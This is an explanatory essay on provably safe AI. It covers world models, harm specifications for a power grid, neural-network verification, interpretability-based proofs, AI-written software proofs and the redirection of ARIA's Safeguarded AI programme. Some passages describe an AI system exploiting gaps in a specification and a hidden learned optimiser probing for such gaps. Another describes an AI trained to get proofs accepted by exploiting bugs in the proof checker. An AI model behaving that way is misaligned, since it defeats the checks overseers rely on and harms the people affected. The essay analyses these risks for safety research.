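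Delgrange offers a research agenda but no new experiments. The closest existing method, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one under all of them. It works in small settings with a fixed dataset, but it needs a lot of data and does not scale to general environments. Recent theory extends the guarantee to deep neural networks, but without a practical algorithm that uses the learned model to choose actions. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss Yoshua Bengio's proposal to weight many theories by how well they fit the evidence. The models at the ambitious end of their scale would come with a proof that they simplify physical law correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists these models as still challenging to construct.

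A safety argument needs a model that represents cause and effect and specifies the limits within which it applies. Today's learned models usually do neither, and better prediction will not be enough to fix this. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing what would happen if visibility suddenly fell during a journey. Training the agent itself to respect safety limits doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), such training does not in general ensure that a safety condition holds under every possible behaviour of the environment.

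The data may be wrong too. A robot that learns from its mistakes needs a way to detect them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which thirteen AI-based detectors judged whether a robot had completed a handling task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. A world model trained on labels of that quality could not support an error estimate near 0.01 percentage points.

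### A limit on harm for a power grid

Even a perfect world model only predicts what will happen. Someone still has to define which outcomes count as harm and how much risk of harm is acceptable. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

Suppose an AI could take over a power grid from human operators, and the harm to avoid is a major blackout. Under the operators, the chance of one is 2% a year, all from storms. The AI would prevent all of those blackouts, but its own faults would cause others, with a probability of 1% a year. If the specification requires that the total risk be no higher than under the operators, the AI passes because it halves the risk. A specification that follows the sample in the original *Safeguarded AI* thesis would instead allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout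 that would not have happened without the AI, and the AI would fail by a factor of 100. Many people would prefer the grid with fewer blackouts, but those who lose power because of the AI's faults might reasonably disagree. To apply the stricter rule, the verifier also needs a model of how the operators would have handled the same storm.

The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. It could mean that the human operators carry on as before, or that the controls stay at their last settings with nobody in charge. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, so a grid that nobody adjusts would soon fail. Compared with an unattended grid, even a controller with a 30% chance of a blackout each year adds no harm, because every blackout would have happened anyway. The same controller has at least a 28% chance of causing a new blackout when compared with the human operators. The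 human baseline can also disappear. Once the AI has run the grid for ten years and the operators have retired, switching it off might be a disaster, and the specification would then tolerate almost anything the AI did.

A proof can also be valid while the system causes harms that the specification leaves out. For example, a controller could avoid blackouts this year by overloading transformers that will fail next year. If the specification measures blackouts by counting homes whose meters report no supply, the controller could lower the voltage until appliances fail while the meters keep running.

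A capable system makes such gaps more dangerous, even without ill will. A random mistake will rarely land in a small gap, but a system that searches for the cheapest controller able to pass the check will tend to find one, because neglecting an unlisted harm usually saves money. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Setting a fixed limit on blackout risk removes the pressure to keep lowering that risk, but the grid company still wants to save money, which favours controllers that neglect harms the specification omits.

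Dalrymple and colleagues propose a better remedy for physical systems, which is to define safety for the system as a whole. For a car, engineers can specify that there must be no collision even if they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. A grid specification can require the frequency to stay within 1% of 50 hertz, the voltage to stay within its permitted range, and every line and transformer to stay below its rated load. Engineers already measure these quantities and know from long experience what happens when they stray outside their limits. Such a specification would not capture every harm, but it would close both gaps described above, which makes the grid one of the more promising cases.

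### Why persuasion is harder

Tegmark and Omohundro also want to stop armies of persuasive bots from manipulating the media. They would require proof that a human is behind each account. That can be checked, but it doesn't establish what a post does to its readers. A person could pass the check and then post text that an AI wrote to manipulate readers.

A specification that limited the harm itself would need a model of the readers. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developers cannot know whose minds to model, because the person who receives an answer might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. A baseline is also hard to find, because without the chatbot a voter might have asked a friend, used another chatbot or not thought about the question at all.

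The conservative approach that worked for pedestrians fails here. Physics limits how fast someone can run into the road, but no comparable limit applies to what someone might do after reading a sentence. If the world model allows every possible reaction, then some reader could respond to any message by hurting someone, so the verifier will reject every message. To allow fewer reactions, the modeller needs a reliable theory of how people respond to what they read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

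People also disagree about what counts as harm. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and a one-sided article may change a vote without containing a false statement. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases. They consider requiring instead that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier could check this only with a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

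A proof can still show that a system follows rules about conduct. A chatbot could be required to identify itself as an AI, for example, or never to contact anyone who has opted out. Such rules are worth having, but a clearly labelled message to a willing reader can satisfy them all and still be highly manipulative.

### Turning intentions into specifications

Programmers face a smaller version of the same problem whenever they ask an AI for code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that appeared twice. Intent formalisation means translating such a request into a specification that a computer can check, and only the user can confirm that the translation is right.

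Expert review doesn't reliably catch mistakes in specifications. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. Across the evaluation, the same method found three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

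AI can also help users work out what they meant. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It might ask the user whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user answers no, the system discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

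When there is no user to consult, the results vary with the material. Specifications written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. A system called 3DGen did much better with network protocols. It turned the informal text of published standards into formal specifications, then used these to produce verified programs for reading 20 data formats. It helped greatly that the standards already described in detail what counts as valid data. Most of the work so far covers self-contained functions, and Lahiri notes that it is unclear what a specification would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

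The same mistakes appear when programs control machines. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed robot runs involved either a success condition missing from the robot's instructions or a check that contradicted those instructions.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a method like TiCoder's for safety specifications, in which AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications disagree and people decide which is right. For the grid, the AI might ask whether the controller may cut off 1,000 homes for an hour to avoid a 1% chance of a city-wide blackout. Engineers and residents could answer that sensibly, and their answers would expose many badly worded rules. But the method only finds cases where the candidates disagree. If none of the specifications mentions transformer wear, they will all allow a controller that overloads the transformers, and nobody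 will be asked about it.

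## Does a safety proof require understanding the inside of a neural network?

Even with a good specification, someone has to prove that an AI system meets it, and most such systems contain a neural network that nobody can interpret. People can prove something about a single output, such as a program or a plan, without looking inside the network that produced it. A proof about everything a network will do over a range of inputs uses the network's weights, but a computer can process those without anyone understanding them. This works for small networks and narrow ranges of inputs. For larger networks or wider ranges, a proof short enough to write down would probably have to rely on the algorithm the network has learned, so people would have to find that algorithm first.

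### Outputs that come with a proof

Proof-carrying code, the subject of Necula's 1998 thesis, lets a computer safely run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The stranger sends a program with a proof that it follows the policy. The owner's computer derives from the program what must be true for the policy to hold, then checks that the proof establishes it.

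Suppose the program adds up 100 numbers stored at positions 0 to 99. A counter i starts at 0, and while i is below 100, the program reads the number at position i and then increases i by one. The owner's computer derives the condition that i must be between 0 and 99 at every read. To make this easy to check, the stranger's proof supplies the fact that i always stays between 0 and 100. This is true at the start, and it stays true because the program reads only while i is below 100, so i is at most 99 at each read and at most 100 after adding one. If someone tampers with the program so that it also reads position 100, the condition becomes false and no proof of it will pass.

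The proof holds no matter who wrote the program, but it shows only that the program follows the policy. A program that adds the numbers incorrectly would still pass unless the policy also defined the correct sum.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a neural network's answers. A model that gets 90% of algebra questions right can still be wrong about the one question a student has just asked. A "self-proving" model gives an answer and then responds to queries from a verifier, a program that people write and analyse in advance. The verifier then accepts or rejects that answer.

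Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer is correct. Such a proof can consist of two multipliers. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21 and the multipliers are −3 and 7, because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 21. A verifier only has to check the sum and confirm that 21 divides both numbers.

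This check never passes a wrong answer. Other verifiers use random questions and have a small, known maximum chance of passing a wrong answer, even if the model has the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. If that chance is at most 1%, a second round with fresh questions lowers it to at most 1 in 10,000. The model can still fail to prove a correct answer, and the user then has to try again or go without a verified answer.

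In principle, interactive proofs of this kind exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including many that would take far too long to solve directly. But someone has to define exactly what counts as a right answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier too, which might extend the method to tasks whose right answers have no exact definition. However, a trained verifier is itself a neural network, so any limit on its errors would need its own proof.

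A gatekeeper can therefore check a plan against a world model without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. But it needs a new proof for every output. A network that steers a car makes many decisions a second, and there may not be time to find a proof for each. Engineers would rather prove something about the network once, before anyone uses it.

### Proofs about everything a network computes

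A trained network is a fixed formula made of many simple steps. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A tiny network with two inputs and two neurons might compute

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove a limit on y. Bound propagation carries ranges through the network one step at a time. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's, so y is at most 2. This bound is valid but too high because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, when only the neuron whose first term is larger can output anything above 0.

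Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise, the first neuron outputs 0 and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1. One split is enough for both neurons here, but each extra neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

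Modern verifiers reduce the need for splitting by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If z stands for x₁ − x₂, then the second neuron receives −z, and

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The two z terms cancel, which gives the exact maximum without a split. But when x₁ and x₂ are equal, the bound is still 1 although y is 0. In a deep network, such gaps build up from layer to layer. The leading verifiers therefore compute bounds, split on a neuron whose sign is still undecided, and repeat until they have settled every case or run out of time.

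No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier. They tested Reluplex on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. One of the ten properties they checked is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

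The same networks now serve as one of the easier-sized tests in an annual competition, with a limit of about two minutes per check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe tasks for networks with anywhere from about 100 to 138 million parameters (the numbers that training sets, mostly weights):

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove or refute |
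|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable within a given region |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold at every state |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice follows ten safety rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A picture keeps its label when every colour value changes slightly |
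| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | The planned settings don't break physical limits by more than a set amount |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label when some or all of its pixels change slightly |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The contestants voted on which sets of tasks to include, so this rate can't be generalized to all networks. Most tasks also concern only inputs very close to a given example. The safety certificates are an exception, because the property has to hold over the whole range of states, but those networks have only two to six inputs.

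Training a network to be easy to verify tends to make it less capable. For one set of tasks, Kaulen trained image classifiers with some of the best methods for this. One classifier labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of all the pictures, the verifier could also prove that the label stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. When the limit was 8 steps, a second classifier of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label stayed correct for 35.5%.

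Verifiers are complicated programs, and eight of the thirteen entrants, including the winner once, gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. When a verifier reports that a property holds, it usually gives no proof that a small, trusted program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108 tasks without a recorded error. AI may therefore help people write verifiers faster, which would make independently checkable proofs more valuable.

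Language models are much harder to verify. The competition includes some text tasks, such as recognising when a user is asking if the system is a robot. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a short list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the classifier of about 4,000 parameters that receives them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that treating the language model as a black box won't work because a verifier that can only send it inputs has to try, in the worst case, every text up to the chosen length.

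Verifiers that use the weights can do a little better. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds for all of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds cover small changes to the numbers that represent each word. But the changes the paper mainly considers are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the range contains no other actual text. The calculation for the whole model also relies on an error estimate from samples, doubled as a safety margin, so it is not a full proof.

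### Using the learned algorithm to shorten a proof

If a network has learned a simple rule, a proof might use that rule instead of checking cases one by one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a task where they could also check every input. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks answered 99.92% of them correctly on average.

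The team first worked out how one network did it, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The network gives each number a share of its attention, which determines how much that number affects the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its share by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies the number it attends to most, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

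This explanation greatly reduces the number of inputs to check. For example, the mathematics of attention guarantees that the network is correct on the input (12, 50, 30, 7) if it is correct on a set of simpler inputs, such as (12, 50, 12, 7) and (30, 50, 30, 7). Each simpler input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Checking all the simpler inputs takes about 34 million arithmetic operations, compared with 140 trillion for running the network on every possible input. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

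Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Using more of their explanation, they cut the work to about 2 million operations, but the best guarantee at that length fell to 70.2%. Without one mathematical trick for combining bounds, the guarantee was 34.9%, and some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. The parts of the proof that they couldn't shorten mostly dealt with parts of the network that they didn't understand, such as exactly how it copies numbers. Proofs of similar length tended to give better guarantees when the explanation matched the network more closely.

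A proof does not logically require understanding, since every input can be checked without it. But understanding makes the proof shorter, and for a large model only a drastically shorter proof would be feasible. Even the 95.3% guarantee is weak by safety standards. It allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks actually make about 13,000. Neither figure would be acceptable if one of those wrong answers could be a catastrophe.

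The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches a network perfectly, and the small differences look like noise. Suppose 100 parts of a network each differ from the explanation by 0.01, in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. In the trained networks, which had only one layer compared with dozens in large language models, attention depends on four matrices multiplied together. When the team simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

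Follow-up work has used the method mainly to compare explanations. Researchers had given conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned these accounts and a new one into proofs, and the new account gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addressed the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a type of layer left unexplained in earlier accounts of networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Language models rely heavily on MLPs, but Gross and colleagues' transformers had none.

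Existing interpretability tools aren't yet accurate enough to supply the explanations. Researchers often read a language model through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to bound how far an autoencoder can depart from GPT-2 when synonyms replace words in a sentence. By training an autoencoder with verification in mind, they reduced the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would survive the synonyms. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases after a single synonym substitution. The bounds also cover only one layer at a time, and the verifiers don't yet scale to the full model.

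### Replacing the network with a program

Program extraction avoids the problem of noise by discarding the network once people know what it has learned. For the four-number task, the extracted program would be a single line that returns the largest number. People could prove this program correct and run it instead of the network, without having to prove that the network behaves like it. The program would get all 16.8 million inputs right, including the ones the network gets wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro favour this route for powerful systems.

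In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction for very small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. According to Gross and colleagues, the internal state of these networks had two dimensions. GPT-2 small, by comparison, uses 768 numbers for each word at every layer. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) addresses the related task of describing attention with programs.

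It is unclear how much of what a neural network learns can be extracted. Finding the largest number in a list has a short exact algorithm, but recognising a dog in a photograph may not. A program that reproduced everything a language model has learned might be as long and unreadable as the network. Extraction therefore seems most promising where a network has learned a short algorithm, and in those cases AI could often write the program directly.

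### Heuristic arguments: estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might deal with the noise by considering what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has been developing this approach, which it calls heuristic arguments. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic question of whether there is a general way to estimate a quantity by reasoning about its structure, treating its parts as independent until someone finds a reason not to.

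The two-neuron network shows how such an estimate can change. If x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, each neuron has a 1 in 8 chance of an output above 0.5. If we treat the neurons as independent, we estimate a 1 in 64 chance that both exceed 0.5. Once we notice that one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, we correct the estimate to zero. A new observation can't overturn a proof this way, but the first estimate took almost no work.

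Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned the idea into an algorithm for networks with random weights. The algorithm calculates how a statistical summary of the network's activity changes from layer to layer until it reaches the output, instead of running inputs through the network. The summary includes averages and correlations, and can include more detailed measures of how the neurons vary together.

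For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had squared error around 10 to 100 times lower than sampling for the same computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough.

The most relevant result for safety is that the algorithm could estimate the probability of rare events. An event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 probably won't occur in 5,695 random inputs, but with about the same amount of computation, the algorithm estimated probabilities that small with a typical error below 30%. If this worked for trained models, developers could estimate the risk of a dangerous action before it happens and train the model to make that action less likely.

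So far it doesn't. Training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack, and an estimate that overlooks this structure can be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues expect to need a record of how training shaped the network. In 2025 the group conjectured that, with such a record, reasoning about a network's structure can always match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour. Even if the conjecture is true, this reasoning would give an estimate, not an upper limit. The difference matters most when an adversary has designed the network, because the adversary can hide the kind of structure that the estimate ignores.

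### Which safety claims depend on interpretability

A company can require a proof that AI-written code stays within its assigned memory before running it, and this needs no interpretability. An engineer with a controller of a few thousand parameters can often use a verifier that processes the weights automatically. But nobody can currently prove that a frontier language model will refuse to help with a bioweapon in every possible conversation. There are too many conversations to check, the bounds that automatic verifiers compute are too loose, and nobody has an explanation of the model accurate enough to shorten the proof. The claim would also need a formal definition of "help".

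Some safety claims are about the inside of a network. A gatekeeper can establish that a plan meets the specification, but not whether the system that wrote it contains a learned optimiser with its own objective. Provably safe AI is meant to work without knowing this, but a system with a hostile objective could exploit any gap in the specification. Interpretability would therefore be useful even to people who check every output, because it could reveal that the system was looking for such gaps.

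## What has been proved so far, and where do the programmes stand?

Formal verification has had its greatest successes with ordinary software, in which programmers chose every instruction. Until recently, the proofs took experts so long that they were impractical for most projects, but AI has greatly reduced the time needed. Over the same period, Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme dropped its plan to build a gatekeeper for frontier AI and turned to protecting software from attack.

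### Verified software before AI

In 2009 researchers announced a proof for a microkernel called seL4. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It controls which programs may use which memory, so a bug there can expose everything that runs on top of it. ARIA, the research agency behind Safeguarded AI, estimates that the proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

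At seL4's rate, verifying 10 million lines of code would take 29,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than code size.

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried formal methods on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. Its teams built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Nora Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert red teams, whose job was to attack the software, could not break it. A red team can attack a proof's assumptions as well as the code, so this is good evidence that verified software can hold up outside the laboratory. But HACMS was about keeping attackers out, which does not guarantee that a helicopter will fly safely.

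These successes did not make formal verification common. Ammann, who took over Safeguarded AI in 2026, writes that the method remains a tool for specialists, largely because it requires so much time and expertise.

### How AI changed the cost of a proof

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann would therefore prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

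The first strong results came in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. Two years later, Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). Claude's task, which people had expected to take years, was to put the existing proof into a form that a computer could check.

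A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need about five months to read the result, so people have to rely on the proof assistant to check it. The number of lines is a poor measure of the work in a proof. Claude wrote the Fermat proof at more than a million lines a day, and at that speed it would match the length of CompCert's proof in about two hours, but CompCert's experts probably put far more work into each line.

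### AI-written proofs about software

Software verification has also improved, though the results are harder to compare. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference probably comes from the tools, because automated solvers do much of the proof in Dafny, while Lean usually needs more of it written out. The scores are also more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to the models that wrote the proofs of 2026.

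In these tasks someone had already written the specification, but for a real program people first have to decide what to prove. Early in 2026, the team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, as a Lean program. They then proved that compressing a file and decompressing the result always gives back the original data. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file at its full size would meet the same specification, and the guarantee doesn't cover files that an attacker has made to confuse the decompressor.

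A much larger project followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal methods firm, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

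Claude proved that 239 of these entry points never crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The program always exits normally, with no memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each entry point.

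The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though Google's project already fuzzed these libraries. This is direct evidence that trying to prove a property can reveal faults that tests miss.

The project could cover so many libraries partly because they all share one specification, that the code shouldn't crash, which doesn't require studying what each library does. However, an image decoder could turn every photograph upside down and still have the property that Claude proved. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Most laptops and phones use other types, which run different machine instructions, so software on them would need further proofs.

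AI can also help build the model that a proof relies on. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. Miden has its own programming language and had almost no tools for developers. Over six months, AI agents built several tools for analysing its code, along with a Lean model of how Miden executes programs. The Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs, which cover a large part of Miden's core library.

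The tools also found real security flaws. One would have let an attacker forge digital signatures and steal money from account holders, because the code failed to check a value that the attacker could supply. An audit like this needs people who know what the machine is for, because whether a freely chosen value is dangerous depends on where it is used.

### Why a theorem is easier than a deployed system

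Mathematicians agree on a short, precise statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is a whole number above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. Someone who trusts Lean only has to check that the theorem at the end of the 13 million lines matches that statement. The theorem will never change, and it doesn't depend on how any machine behaves.

A proof about a program may leave out something the machine does when it runs the program. Suppose a login program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. Engineers could prove that it accepts only the correct password, and the proof would be valid even if its specification didn't cover time. But the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with the right letter, so an attacker with a precise clock can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password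 of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208 (26 per letter).

ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the circuits, because an attacker can target any layer below the proved one. The libraries project has already reached the compiled program. Lower layers often have no formal description to start from. Manufacturers usually specify a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and ambiguities come to light when two processors behave differently. Researchers are still working out how to describe what happens when several processor cores share memory.

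Large systems are also hard to verify because a modern program often depends on programs at other organisations, which don't share their code. Saxe (2026) considers this problem fundamental in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*. Nobody can see the whole system, so any proof about it has to simplify the hidden parts, perhaps dangerously. For example, a shop can verify its own website but must make assumptions about its payment company's software. Saxe is right that this rules out a proof of the whole system, but a proof for one component can still be valuable if it covers every message the other side might send, as the no-crash proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes.

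Many cyberattacks don't exploit faulty code. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes phishing, other ways of deceiving people, and tampering with suppliers. On that estimate, even perfect proofs for all software would not prevent the other 60–70% of the cost.

The reliability of the proof checker also matters more when proofs are easy to produce. People usually write proofs to show that something is true, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted may exploit a bug in the checker instead. Kleppmann thinks this is close to impossible, since the checker is small and can itself be proved correct. Ammann is more cautious and lists proof checkers among the software most worth verifying. Running several independent checkers would reduce the risk, because a false proof would have to pass all of them.

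### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, under Dalrymple's direction, to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also had the political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper. One part of the programme would build the languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, another would develop the AI, and a third would try the result on real problems.

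The first part began with theory. ARIA funded 22 projects to develop a common mathematical language for describing uncertain systems and what counts as safe behaviour in them. The plan was to give it a single definition about as long as a dissertation. The language has to describe systems such as power stations, where software makes decisions in discrete steps while temperatures change continuously and equipment fails at random.

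For the AI work, ARIA (2025) planned to give one £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation, which would need strong governance and security. Up to five teams would first share £1 million to develop their proposals.

The applications part started in April 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that Oxford would lead two of the projects and that nine teams across the UK were involved. Under the same programme, a separate team at the start-up HASH studied how AI could improve the supply of medicines. Its members interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and picked out the most promising uses. ARIA now says they are working with industrial partners to test solutions. This is useful groundwork, but it isn't yet a case of an AI system running a supply chain under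 a proven limit on harm.

### Why ARIA changed course

On ARIA's original timetable, applications for the £18 million grant closed on 1 October 2025, but by late November the agency had cancelled the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities a specialised team would have developed were therefore likely to appear soon in general-purpose models, which made such a team seem much less valuable. Dalrymple had come to think that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, and the agency's chief technology officer then raised the idea of stopping immediately.

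ARIA moved the money to the tools so that any later AI models could use them. The evidence largely supports Dalrymple's forecast about proof-writing. Within a year, a general-purpose model had written the proofs for the 123 libraries, and the systems Cao and colleagues used to find safety certificates also relied on a language model. There is less evidence on the rest of the workflow, since writing an adequate world model is a different skill from finding a proof.

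In the first months of 2026, ARIA also cancelled its next call for projects applying the work to physical systems such as energy networks. Existing projects would run to their planned end, and a few might be extended. ARIA said that progress in frontier AI had disproved one hypothesis behind the plan, namely that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. For instance, a company could give customers only designs that had passed a gatekeeper. But this does little to stop a criminal who can get an equally capable model that has no gatekeeper.

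Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, became its director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA.

In May 2026, Ammann published a new programme thesis. According to the thesis, the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with its software. Its tools would extend from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and scientific models.

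The new tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working at once. Ammann wants a kind of database that accepts a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, so that other agents can build on it without rechecking it. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the system would merge the results. If two changes conflicted, the system would identify the rule that their combination broke. Ammann compares the ambition to that of the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's business databases.

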